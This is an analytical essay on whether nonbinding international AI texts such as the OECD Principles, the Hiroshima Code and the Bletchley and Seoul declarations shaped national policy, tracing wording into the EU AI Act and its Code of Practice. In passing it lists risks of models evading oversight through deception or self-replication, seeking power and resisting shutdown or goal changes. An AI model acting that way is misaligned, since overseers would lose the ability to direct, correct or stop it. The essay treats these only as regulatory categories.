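# Whether the wording of nonbinding intergovernmental AI texts changes national policy

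## The texts, their risk wording and the ways they could affect policy

Since 2019, governments have stated their shared view of the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) mostly in nonbinding texts, which create no legal duty for those who adopt them. Lawyers also call such texts soft law. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy democracies, adopted principles for AI in 2019. Later, the G7 issued a code of conduct for developers, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, and governments at the AI summits in Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris issued declarations.

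In the same years, many of the same governments passed AI laws, founded institutes to test advanced models and collected safety promises from companies. Some of those laws and promises closely resemble the international texts, but resemblance is weak evidence of influence. It is even weaker evidence that the texts' words about danger (their risk wording) led governments or companies to do anything they would not have done anyway.

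### What "nonbinding" means, and why governments choose it

According to the notes to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), OECD Decisions bind every member that does not abstain, while Recommendations "are not legally binding". Recommendations express a political commitment, and the OECD expects governments to do their best to carry them out. It relies on reporting rather than court enforcement. The OECD Council told the digital policy committee to report on implementation within five years of the latest revision and at least every ten years after that.

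Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal gave the standard account of why states choose soft law in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000). They rate international agreements on three scales. Obligation is how far an agreement legally binds its parties, precision is how exactly it defines the conduct it requires, and delegation is how far the parties let someone else, such as a court, interpret it, monitor compliance and settle disputes. Hard law scores high on all three, while soft law is weaker on at least one. Soft law is easier to negotiate and leaves governments more control over their own affairs. It also spares them detailed rules for a problem that nobody understands yet, and lets states that want different things agree on what they share and negotiate the rest later. However, soft promises are less credible because a government can abandon them with few consequences.

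AI fits this account well. The technology changes quickly, and the OECD Council replaced its definition of an AI system in November 2023, then revised the principles again in May 2024, a pace few treaties could match. Approval is also quick. The EU's member states voted in writing on whether the Union should endorse the Paris summit statement of February 2025. The vote opened on 5 February, and the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that it closed at 19:09 the next evening with every delegation in favour. By contrast, the EU AI Act, a binding regulation, took more than three years from proposal to adoption. Governments that can approve a text in two days may already agree on everything in it, or they may expect it to require nothing of them.

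### The seven texts

The OECD AI Principles are the oldest of the main texts, and later drafters built on them. G20 leaders welcomed principles drawn from them at Osaka in June 2019, and the OECD now counts 47 adherents. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (the Hiroshima Code) lists eleven actions for companies and other developers of the most powerful models. Crouse (2023), in *G7 Countries Establish Voluntary AI Code of Conduct*, dates its release to 30 October 2023.

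Within days, delegates at a British summit agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. The summit was about "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the best of the day. A follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024 produced three government texts: a leaders' declaration, an annex on safety science and a longer statement by ministers. The Australian Government reproduces all three in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

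UN diplomats wrote more about development than about danger, and they left out military AI. According to Mishra (2024), in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, the United States led the drafting of resolution 78/265 and more than 120 other states backed it. Six months later the Assembly adopted the *Global Digital Compact*, a wider agreement on digital technology with a chapter on AI. The United Nations (2024) reported that the Assembly adopted it by consensus after setting aside a last-minute amendment from Russia, Iran and others. The Paris statement came last, and its signatories included 58 countries, the EU and the African Union (Business Standard, 2025).

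| Text | Date | Adopters | Strongest risk wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | 22 May 2019; revised 8 November 2023 and 3 May 2024 | 47 adherents | "undue harm" (added in 2024) |
| Hiroshima Code of Conduct | 30 October 2023 | G7 countries and the EU | a "chain reaction" that could affect "an entire city" |
| Bletchley Declaration | 1–2 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024 | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
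| UN General Assembly resolution 78/265 | 21 March 2024 | The whole Assembly, without a vote | "accidents and compound threats from malicious actors" |
| Seoul Declaration and Ministerial Statement | 21 and 22 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU; 27 countries and the EU | "severe risks", including models that "evade human oversight" |
| Global Digital Compact | 22 September 2024 | The whole Assembly, by consensus | "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known" |
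| Paris summit statement | 10–11 February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union | Risks to the integrity of information; no mention of catastrophe |

The strongest language dates from between October 2023 and May 2024, and the signatories changed as the wording did. China signed at Bletchley and sent delegates to the ministerial meetings in Seoul, but did not join the agreement there, as MLex reported in *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). Brazil and Ireland are also missing from the Seoul ministers' list, while Mexico and New Zealand are on it although they had not been at Bletchley. The United States and the United Kingdom, which had hosted the first summit, were the two prominent countries that did not sign in Paris.

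### Intensity, specificity and instruction

People may call a text "strong" for its intensity, specificity or instruction. Intensity is how severe the harm it names is, and the most severe wording in the seven texts is Bletchley's "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Specificity is how exactly a text names a danger. The G7 governments, for instance, asked developers to look for "self-replicating" models, meaning models that make copies of themselves. Instruction is what a text tells governments or companies to do, and by when. The General Assembly called on states to "refrain from or cease the use" of AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law.

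A text can score high on one of these and low on the others. The Bletchley Declaration has the most alarming adjective of the seven texts but hardly any instructions. Its signatories resolved to cooperate, support a scientific research network and build "respective risk-based policies", and they accepted that their approaches might differ. The only date they set was for meeting again in 2024. Some early critics wanted more detail, according to ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval*, although the declaration singles out cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation.

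The Hiroshima Code is far more specific. Its list of dangers covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the discovery of software vulnerabilities, interference with critical infrastructure, and models that train other models. Developers who endorse it commit to "devote attention" to these dangers "as appropriate", which leaves them wide discretion. Governments promise little beyond proposing monitoring tools. The drafters presented the code as a stopgap for use while governments develop "more enduring and/or detailed" rules.

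By contrast, the draft UN General Assembly resolution *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) contains the blunt verb "cease", and no other text on the list has one like it. But the draft does not name any system that states should switch off or set a date for doing so, and each government judges for itself which systems the sentence containing "cease" covers. Most of the text after that sentence lists things that states should encourage or promote "where appropriate".

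The ministers in Seoul came closest to combining specific wording with an instruction. They described a model that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons, and one that could escape oversight through deception or by replicating itself without human approval. They planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds, the points at which such risks would become severe without safeguards, and aimed to have proposals ready before the next summit in France. Outsiders can check whether the proposals appeared on time, but the ministers called the plan an "ambition", and it covered only proposals.

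Negotiators give up some of these properties to reach agreement. In the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact Zero Draft*, the AI objective began with "Govern". By *Global Digital Compact rev. 2*, dated 26 June 2024, this had become "Enhance international governance", and the final version keeps that phrase. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Unpacking Global Digital Compact* describes the text as growing vaguer with each revision so that everyone could accept it.

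The compact is vague, but its AI commitments include creating a new multidisciplinary body within the UN, according to the ITU's *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity*. The General Assembly followed through on 26 August 2025, when it settled the terms of a 40-member scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance (CADE, *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, 2025). The compact's risk wording is mild, but its instruction was addressed to an organisation that could carry it out. This was an easy case, because UN members were setting up a UN body and no parliament had to pass a law, but it shows that a text can produce an institution without alarming language about risk.

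Abbott and Snidal's scales don't measure the intensity of wording. A government that writes "catastrophic" doesn't thereby take on more obligation, define conduct more precisely or give power to a third party. Even specificity is related to, but different from, their precision, which concerns required conduct, since a text can describe a danger in detail without calling for any action. If alarming adjectives change policy, they must do so by persuading people or giving them something to quote.

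### Four levels of effect

A text can have four levels of influence. At the lowest, officials or legislators cite it. At the second, they copy its words. At the third, a government creates a duty, a public body or a budget. At the highest, conduct changes, as when a developer runs a test it would have skipped or holds back a model.

Citations are common, partly because the texts cite one another. The Seoul Declaration mentions the Bletchley summit, the Hiroshima Code, the OECD Principles and the UN resolution within a few paragraphs. The OECD's 2024 review concluded that its Recommendation is a "significant and useful international reference" in national policymaking. That claim mainly concerns the lowest level, and it comes from the organisation that wrote the text.

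The OECD says that the EU, the Council of Europe, the United States and the UN all use its definition of an AI system in laws, regulations or guidance. If so, wording from a nonbinding text has been widely copied. But a definition determines which systems a law covers and doesn't address how dangerous they are, so its adoption can't be credited to the OECD's description of harm, which is restrained in any case.

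A text need not pass through the levels in order. A minister can found a testing institute after a summit without citing the declaration, and a legislature can copy a paragraph into a preamble that never binds a company. The third and fourth levels matter most for policy, but they are also the most affected by other causes, such as elections, lobbying, accidents and new model releases.

### Routes from a text to a policy

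Political scientists use the term policy diffusion when one government's choice depends partly on what others have chosen or written. Beth Simmons, Frank Dobbin and Geoffrey Garrett grouped the explanations for diffusion into four types in *The International Diffusion of Liberalism* (2006), an article about the spread of free markets and democracy. Each type leads to different expectations about AI policy.

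Coercion means that a powerful state or organisation makes others adopt a policy, for instance by attaching conditions to loans or market access. The AI texts carry no conditions, so if coercion is what changes policy, they should have little effect by themselves. When a small country adopts rules similar to the OECD's or the EU's, the reason should be a trade interest, and the wording on risk should make no difference.

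Governments compete for investment and customers, so each watches what its competitors impose on industry and tries to keep its own rules similar. A government is therefore likely to copy the parts of a text that make trade easier, such as shared definitions and standards, and to delay costly duties until its rivals accept them too. The OECD Council had this motive in mind in 2019 when it spoke of making trustworthiness a "competitive parameter in the global marketplace". Strong risk wording might even discourage regulation if ministers feared that acting without other countries would drive developers abroad.

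Learning means that governments change their minds because they acquire information. An official learns very little from an adjective alone, but could learn a good deal from a description, backed by test results, of how a model might help someone make a weapon. Specific wording should therefore matter more than strong wording. Whether a government signed should hardly matter, since one that stayed away from Seoul can read the same evidence. The ministers there pointed to such evidence, an interim international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI.

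Emulation occurs when governments seek standing by adopting what respected peers have adopted, because it has come to be seen as the proper thing to have, whether or not it works. Emulation should produce similar names, mission statements and phrases across countries, but large differences in staff, money and legal powers. There could be plenty of activity at the second and third levels and very little at the fourth.

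The texts could also affect policy through domestic politics. *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (Simmons, 2009) argues that human rights treaties work mainly because people inside a country use them to put an issue on the agenda, sue or organise. Those treaties are binding, and a plaintiff can do less with a declaration. But a campaigner can still quote the word "catastrophic" to a minister whose government signed it, and an official who needs money for a testing team can cite the Seoul promise on thresholds. Unusually, the intensity of the risk wording plausibly matters here, because it can prompt headlines and parliamentary questions. Instructions in the text give critics a standard for judging what the government has done. These effects should be largest in countries with a free press, active legislators and organised interest in AI, and evidence of them should appear in hearings and consultation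 papers.

Abbott and Snidal also expect that, if governments choose soft texts because they are uncertain, some will move to binding rules as the uncertainty shrinks, starting with the provisions that drafters have already made precise. The G7's remark about "more enduring" regulation reads like a plan to do this.

### The selection objection

All these accounts assume there was an effect to explain. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom gave the main reason to doubt this in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). Other scholars had noticed that states mostly obey the treaties they sign, even without punishment, and had concluded that enforcement mattered less than people thought. Downs and his co-authors replied that states choose what to sign. They called an agreement deep if it makes its parties depart from what they would have done without it. They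 argued that most agreements with excellent compliance are shallow, so states can obey them with almost no change in behavior. Deeper agreements create more temptation to cheat and so need more enforcement.

By this reasoning, the seven AI texts should be shallow because they have no enforcement. Signatories would have similar policies afterwards because they already had similar intentions, governments would leave when the wording began to constrain them, and drafters would soften it to keep them. China's absence from the Seoul ministerial agreement and the retreat from "Govern" in the Global Digital Compact are both consistent with this, but neither proves it, and China may have had other reasons. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, welcome the G7's framework as a promising sign of international alignment. On Downs's account, that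 alignment could be real without the framework having added to it.

The objection that governments sign only what they already intend to do has limits. A ministry may want to act while the treasury refuses to pay, and a signed text can influence that dispute. Governments also change. The Biden administration signed at Bletchley and Seoul, but the Trump administration refused to sign in Paris, so it inherited American commitments from 2023 and 2024 that it had never meant to make. If any survived the change of government, intention alone would not explain it. A state that already planned to act may also take the form or timing of its policy from a text. Still, signing these texts required so little of governments that the sensible starting assumption is that they signed what suited them, unless there is evidence that a text changed their course.

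### The common-source problem

Shared drafters are a separate difficulty from selection, which concerns what governments intended. If the same officials and companies help draft an international text and then a national policy, the two will match even if nobody consulted the first while writing the second.

These texts overlap with national policymaking. The more than 50 experts who worked on the OECD Principles came from government, industry, trade unions, civil society, universities and the technical community, and they met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The G7 announced the Hiroshima Code on the same day that President Biden issued his executive order on AI, as VentureBeat noted in *To promote safe, secure, trustworthy AI, G7 introduces voluntary code of conduct*. *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, from the American AI company Inflection AI, describes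 the code as building on the commitments that companies made at the White House in July 2023. Those commitments already included attention to models that might copy themselves, so if an American developer later tests for that danger, the G7's wording may have had no influence on the decision.

The UN draft resolution of March 2024 shares wording with the G7's Hiroshima Code. Both texts refer to "reliable content authentication and provenance mechanisms", "where technically feasible", and give watermarks that identify a picture as machine-made as an example. Both also include a passage on the "capabilities, limitations and domains of appropriate" use of AI systems. The overlap is almost certainly not a coincidence, but it doesn't show how the wording reached the UN draft. Diplomats in New York may have borrowed from the code, or American officials may have brought the same language to both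 negotiations, since the United States belongs to the G7 and led the drafting at the UN.

An international text may affect national policy even when the same person wrote both. An official who is losing an argument at home can get a sentence into the international text, then present it at home as an obligation that partners expect the country to honour. Only dated records from inside the government could show that this had happened.

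### Four tests for the evidence

The easiest test to apply is whether the people writing the national policy saw the text's wording before they made their decision. A text cannot have caused a policy that officials had already settled, and many claims of influence fail this test. The publication date is often the wrong one to use, because officials may have seen a draft earlier. The OECD's committee approved a draft in March 2019, two months before ministers adopted it, and sponsors circulated the UN draft ten days before the vote.

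Distinctive wording can help show that two documents are connected. The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" appears in the Hiroshima Code, the UN resolution, the Seoul texts and the title of the American executive order, so its presence in a national strategy is almost no evidence of where the strategy came from. The Hiroshima phrase about a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community" is odd and clumsy enough to link the documents that contain it, so its presence in the EU AI Act deserves a close look. Showing which document influenced the other also requires dates, and even then both may have drawn on a common source.

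Domestic records such as explanatory memoranda, committee hearings, impact assessments and budget requests sometimes show which international text officials had in mind and what they wanted it for. Citations are most useful as evidence when they appear early and support a specific choice, for example when an official defends a particular clause by pointing to an international commitment. A reference that appears only in the press release may have been added for show. The lack of a citation is also inconclusive, because officials borrow without acknowledgement and have little reason to credit a foreign summit for an idea they present as their own minister's.

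The most demanding test is to compare states that adopted a text with states that did not, but this is barely possible for several of the seven texts. The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265 without a vote, so there is no group of refusing states to compare. Some states have not adhered to the OECD Principles, but China, which is not an OECD member, belongs to the G20 and so welcomed principles drawn from the same document. The summits offer more contrast. Brazil, China and Ireland signed at Bletchley but are absent from the Seoul ministers' list, although Ireland is a poor comparison because the EU signed in Seoul and its AI law applies in Ireland. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration almost a year late, so its policy can be compared before and after. These cases are few, and a government that declines to sign usually has a reason, which may explain its later policy better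 than the missing signature does.

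## Wording copied into law: the OECD definition and the EU list of AI dangers

Two passages in the EU AI Act closely match nonbinding texts that governments had agreed earlier, so wording from those texts became part of binding law. The Act's definition of an AI system follows the OECD's. Most of its list of dangers from the most capable general-purpose models repeats the G7's Hiroshima Code almost word for word. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* contrasts the Act, in force since 1 August 2024, with the ethics guidelines and recommendations that regulators elsewhere mostly chose.

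The OECD definition shows how readily lawmakers copy wording, but it contains almost nothing about risk, so the list of dangers is a better test of whether wording about risk affects policy.

### The definition, from 2019 to 2024

In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as a "machine-based system" that produces predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives" and so influences "real or virtual environments". The European Commission used the same phrase about human-defined objectives in its April 2021 proposal for the AI Act. But its definition covered only "software" built with techniques listed in an annex. It also counted "content" as an output, which the OECD had not.

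The European Parliament then moved closer to the OECD. Biometric Update's *EU AI Act definition of AI aligns with OECD definition* relayed a March 2023 Euractiv report of a political agreement on what was effectively the OECD's definition. In its negotiating position of 14 June 2023, Parliament replaced "software" with "machine-based system" and dropped the annex. It also proposed changing a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, to align the definition "closely" with the work of international organisations. The adopted Act keeps that aim in Recital 12. This is unusually good evidence for a claim about soft law, because lawmakers recorded during the negotiations that they meant to follow outside work on a particular clause.

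However, Parliament's version included two phrases that were not in the OECD definition at the time: "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical or virtual environments". The OECD Council adopted both on 8 November 2023, almost five months later.

| Feature | OECD, May 2019 | Commission, April 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | OECD, November 2023 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | Machine-based system | Software using listed techniques | Machine-based system | Machine-based system | Machine-based system |
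| Objectives | Human-defined | Human-defined | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit |
| "Content" as an output | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Environments | Real or virtual | Those the software interacts with | Physical or virtual | Physical or virtual | Physical or virtual |
| "Infers" from input | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Adaptiveness" after deployment | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

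The verb "infers" also had a European precedent. The draft from the Council of the European Union, where the member states negotiate, described a system that "infers how to achieve" its objectives. Of the OECD's main additions, only adaptiveness had no counterpart in any of the three EU drafts.

In a post about the revision, the OECD gives technical reasons for most of the changes, such as making clear that the Principles apply to generative AI. It explains the switch from "real" to "physical" partly as a way to align with "other international processes". It also gives a strategic reason, that the update could "foster broad alignment" with policy elsewhere, including in the EU and Japan, and so reinforce the OECD's "foundational position" in AI governance. The OECD therefore revised its text with the EU's law in mind, which means the OECD and EU texts influenced each other.

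Negotiators in the final talks in Brussels adopted the OECD's revised wording almost unchanged. *OECD updates its definition of artificial intelligence* (2023), a notice from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, relayed a report on 10 November that the new definition would be the basis for the definition in the EU's AI Act. The negotiators reached their deal a month later. *First Analysis of the EU Artifical Intelligence Act* (2024), a French legal commentary, calls the result a flexible definition inspired by the OECD's. This description is fair but incomplete, because some of the wording that the EU took from the OECD had first appeared in EU drafts.

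Publication dates can't establish who thought of each phrase. The Commission takes part in OECD work, so people in Brussels may have known in early 2023 what wording the OECD was discussing. The Commission and the OECD may also both have drawn on a third text. Floridi (2023), in *On the Brussels-Washington Consensus About the Legal Definition of Artificial Intelligence*, found the phrase about human-defined objectives in a standard on AI terminology from ISO, the international standards body. ISO published the standard in 2022, but drafts had circulated since the project began in 2018. Floridi thinks it plausible that the European and American definitions owe their approach to ISO, at least indirectly. The standard also lists "content" first among the outputs, as the Commission did.

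Experts also worked on more than one of these texts. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) traces most regulatory and standards definitions to a few sources, above all a 2019 OECD paper and a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Russell later helped write the OECD's 2023 revision of its definition.

### What the definition changed

The choice between the phrases had legal consequences, whoever wrote them first. Floridi worried that the Commission's software-only wording would give makers of fridges, washing machines and cars a reason to leave AI out of their products to escape the law. Under the final wording, a regulator does not have to decide whether a product is software or whether its method is on a list.

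The OECD's ambiguities spread along with its wording. Sun and colleagues argue that successive OECD texts blurred the line between an AI model, which is the trained core, and an AI system, which is the model plus the components that make it usable. The AI Act gives model providers and system providers different duties. If a company modifies someone else's model and builds a product around it, the blurred line makes it harder to tell which duties apply.

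The deletion of "human-defined" is the closest the definition comes to the subject of danger. The OECD wanted to cover systems whose objectives nobody had programmed explicitly, including a system "capable of learning new objectives". Floridi called the deletion a mistake that "opens the door to potential sci-fi scenarios" in which AI systems have selfish aims. But a legislature can adopt the phrase "explicit or implicit objectives" without judging whether such systems are a threat, and there is no sign that the EU's negotiators meant it as a warning.

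### Spread beyond the EU

According to the OECD (2024) report to ministers, both the AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights adopted the updated definition. The report is dated 24 April 2024, a few weeks before the Council of Europe adopted the convention and the EU's member states gave the Act final approval, but its claim proved correct. The convention's definition is almost identical to the OECD's, and the drafters credit the OECD's November 2023 revision in their explanatory report. The convention is a treaty, so it binds the states that ratify it.

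The OECD report is weaker evidence about other countries, since the organisation was judging its own influence. The report relied partly on a questionnaire sent to governments' delegates in December 2023 and partly on lists of policies that national officials submit twice a year. Officials who fill in an OECD form on implementing the OECD Principles are likely to mention them. Neither source can show what a government would have done without the Principles, even where the report cites national AI strategies that draw on them. Only the definition's influence has support from outside the OECD. Sun and colleagues reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, including key ones from the EU, the United States and China, and found that most of the regulatory and standards definitions derive from the OECD's frameworks.

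The United States copied the definition before the EU did. The National AI Initiative Act, which became law on 1 January 2021, reproduces the 2019 definition almost word for word. It also includes a longer explanation from the OECD's experts, in which systems "perceive" environments and use "model inference" to reach options for action. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 adopted the statute's definition by reference. The OECD replaced its 2019 definition nine days later. Floridi complained that the order's definition did not mention "content" and so, read strictly, left out much of generative AI.

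In *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook from Aspen Digital, Adams, Bogen and colleagues (2026) concentrate on the United States and a few foreign texts that influenced its legislators, so their work is no guide to the rest of the world. They find the 2021 statute's definition in many federal bills and in executive orders from both the Biden and Trump administrations. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 uses the OECD's updated version, which the handbook dates to 2024, although the OECD Council adopted it in November 2023. The Trump administration, which refused to sign the Paris statement, therefore went on using a definition from the OECD. By then the definition was also in American law, so an official could use it without thinking about the OECD.

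American drafters had other choices. A 2018 defence law had already defined AI in five ways, one of them covering systems "designed to think or act like a human", and many federal bills borrow from that law instead of the OECD. Other bills avoid the term and regulate automated decisions. The Aspen handbook, drawing on interviews and background conversations with legislative staff and others who draft policy, reports that people often reuse definitions whole or with light changes, even for laws with very different goals, and can see little of the assumptions behind them. On this evidence, the OECD's wording spread because it was available, respectable and convenient for trade. That is real influence, but it would probably have been the same if the OECD had written nothing about harm.

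### One list of dangers in four documents

The list of dangers began with voluntary safety commitments that seven companies made to the Biden administration in July 2023. ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

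In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies promised to test major new models before release by having people try to make them do harm, which is called red-teaming. In designing the tests, they would "give significant attention" to five kinds of danger: help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons; cyber capabilities; the effects of connecting a model to tools and other systems; the capacity of models to copy themselves; and societal risks such as bias.

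Three months later the G7 used an expanded version of the list in Action 1 of the Hiroshima Code. Negotiators on the AI Act then put most of that version into Recital 110, which explains systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. In July 2025, the Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can use to show they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter lists four risks that every signatory must assess.

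| Danger | White House commitments, July 2023 | Hiroshima Code, October 2023 | Recital 110, 2024 | EU Code of Practice, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Biological, chemical, radiological | Adds nuclear weapons and non-state actors | Keeps nuclear, omits non-state actors | One of the four named risks |
| Cyberattack | Help with finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | Adds "offensive" | Omits the G7's note on defensive uses | One of the four |
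| Physical systems | Capacity to control them | Adds interference with critical infrastructure | As in the G7 text | Infrastructure comes under cyberattack |
| Self-replication | Models that copy themselves | Adds models that train other models | As in the G7 text | A possible cause of loss of control |
| Loss of control | Not listed | Not listed | "unintended issues of control" | One of the four |
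| Bias and discrimination | Listed | Listed | Listed | Not one of the four, but companies must consider it |
| Disinformation | Not listed | Listed | Listed | Replaced by "harmful manipulation", one of the four |
| Chain reaction affecting a city | Not listed | Listed | As in the G7 text | Not one of the four |
| The word "catastrophic" | Not in the list | Absent | Absent | Not in the four definitions |

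The phrase on self-replication shows how closely the documents are related. The White House wrote of "the capacity for models to make copies of themselves". The G7 changed this to the more awkward "risks from models of making copies of themselves" and added "or training other models". The European Commission's *Recital 110* page has the G7's phrase exactly. It also has the sentence about a chain reaction that could affect an entire city, unchanged.

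A missing comma is even better evidence of copying. In the White House text, the companies' promises covered weapons "development, design, acquisition, or use". The Hiroshima Code omits the comma after "design", leaving the meaningless phrase "design acquisition", and Recital 110 contains the same error. Scholars of old manuscripts use shared mistakes like this to work out which copy came from which, because two scribes rarely make the same mistake independently. By the same reasoning, whoever wrote the recital was working from the G7's list or a draft of it, not directly from the White House text.

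The recital also has an error of its own. The G7 wrote of "the ways in which systems can enable vulnerability discovery", but the recital has "the ways in vulnerability discovery", apparently because someone removed one word too many when shortening the sentence.

By 2025 self-replication was no longer listed as a separate danger. The Code of Practice includes it with deception, power-seeking and resistance to goal changes among the things that could lead to loss of control. The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The change makes sense because a model that copies itself is mainly a danger if nobody can stop it.

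### The Bletchley phrase, and the word left behind

The concern about control came from the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which warned of "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Recital 110 contains exactly those words and lists them first, before the G7's dangers. Neither the White House list nor the Hiroshima Code has anything like them. The timing also fits, since the negotiators reached their deal about five weeks after the Bletchley summit.

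The Bletchley sentence appears a few lines before "serious, even catastrophic, harm" in the same paragraph. That later phrase was the strongest wording any of these governments had agreed, but lawmakers put only the earlier, more specific phrase into the recital. The reason is not on record. It may be that the recital lists kinds of danger, and "catastrophic" is a degree of harm. The Act also has its own way of marking severity, with a legal definition of systemic risk based on a model's capabilities, its reach and its foreseeable effects on health, safety, security, rights or society.

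The phrase on control also outlasted most summit language. The Code of Practice lists misalignment "with human intent" as one way people could lose control of a model. This is probably the best example of risk wording from an international declaration coming close to an enforceable duty. But its drafters hardly needed Bletchley to think of the problem. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who chaired one of the Code's drafting groups, had been warning about loss of control since 2023 and also led the scientific report that the Bletchley summit commissioned.

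### From "attention" to duty

The four documents differ a great deal in legal force, and the instruction to pay attention to the dangers became weaker as the list moved from voluntary promises into a binding law. In Washington, the companies voluntarily promised "significant attention" to the dangers. In the Hiroshima Code this became a commitment to "devote attention", and only "as appropriate". Recital 110 says that "international approaches" had identified "the need to pay attention" to the listed risks, without directing anyone in particular to do so.

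Courts use recitals to interpret the articles of an EU law, but the EU's Court of Justice has held that recitals have no binding force of their own and cannot justify departing from the articles. Recital 110 alone would therefore impose no obligations on developers.

The duties come from the articles. Article 51 defines when a general-purpose model counts as having systemic risk, and it presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Article 55 requires developers of such models to evaluate and test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Neither article mentions weapons, self-replication or chain reactions. A developer, regulator or judge who wants to know which risks Article 55 covers would naturally turn to the borrowed list in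 Recital 110.

Article 56 also links the list to the duties. It requires the EU's AI Office to encourage codes of practice "taking into account international approaches", nearly the same phrase that introduces the G7's dangers in the recital. The drafters of the Code of Practice therefore had a legal reason to look at the list, and the four risks they chose include its two most detailed entries, on weapons and cyberattack.

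Companies can use the Code of Practice to show compliance, but they don't have to sign it if they can show compliance some other way. Meta refused to sign, but it has the same duties under Article 55 as companies that did. A signatory has to test its models for the four risks, decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and send its findings to the AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, order changes and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers came from the EU's own legislation, and none of the earlier documents had anything comparable.

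### Could the list have reached Brussels without the G7?

The specific wording almost certainly reached Brussels through the G7. The additions to the White House list, the bad grammar and the missing comma all point to the Hiroshima Code or its drafts as the source. The recital also credits "international approaches" without naming any.

It is much less clear that the G7 persuaded the EU of anything. The EU takes part in the G7, and Commission officials worked on the Hiroshima Code while the AI Act was being negotiated. When the G7 released the Code, the Commission presented it as an international complement to the binding rules that Parliament and the member states were finishing. The same officials may have taken the list from one set of talks to the other, or even written parts of it for the G7 with the AI Act in mind. The chain-reaction sentence, for instance, has no source in the White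 House text and sounds much closer to the EU's idea of systemic risk. Only drafts from the G7 negotiations could show who proposed it.

Parliament had also decided to regulate these models before the Hiroshima Code existed. Its June 2023 position required their developers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. That list did not specifically mention biological weapons or models that copy themselves, so the international texts may have widened the range of dangers that legislators considered. But legislators could also have found those dangers in the White House promises, the preparations for the British summit and the companies' own publications. Without the G7, the AI Act would probably still have covered weapons and cyberattacks, in different words. It might well have left out the risk of a chain reaction,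 though the Code of Practice does not include that among its four risks.

### Why similar national rules prove little

The recital is a favourable case because the borrowing is visible in its wording, whereas most claims about the Hiroshima Code rest on general resemblance. Habuka and Socol de la Osa compared the Code with the rules of Canada, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and found a significant overlap. They call this interoperability, meaning that a company could satisfy several sets of rules without duplicating work. Their comparison supports that claim but doesn't show that the Code caused the overlap, and they themselves write that the Code "builds upon and aligns closely with existing policies across G7 members".

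The American, Canadian and British documents all predate the Hiroshima Code, so their similarity to it does not show that the published Code influenced them. The American framework for managing AI risk came out in January 2023, nine months before the Code, and the White House promises followed in July. Canada issued its own voluntary code for generative AI in September. The British guidance that Habuka and Socol de la Osa call "highly compatible" with the Hiroshima Code appeared on 27 October, three days before it.

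Much of what they say about later rules is a proposal. They suggest that the EU could integrate the Hiroshima Code into its codes of practice, and that Britain could use the Code to inform its own rules. They also think the Code's lack of specificity limits its practical use, and they recommend that the G7 consider borrowing from the AI Act's treatment of systemic risk. In that case, the law would influence the nonbinding text, rather than the reverse.

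Japan is the exception. Its ministries published AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024, and according to Habuka and Socol de la Osa, they directly incorporated the Hiroshima principles for advanced AI. The guidelines came after the principles, and the link is explicit. But the guidelines are voluntary, and Japan had done more than most to shape the principles because it chaired the G7 during the negotiations. When members of Japan's ruling party proposed a binding law for advanced models in February 2024, the requirements they listed matched the promises American companies had made to the White House.

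## Legislative histories outside the EU

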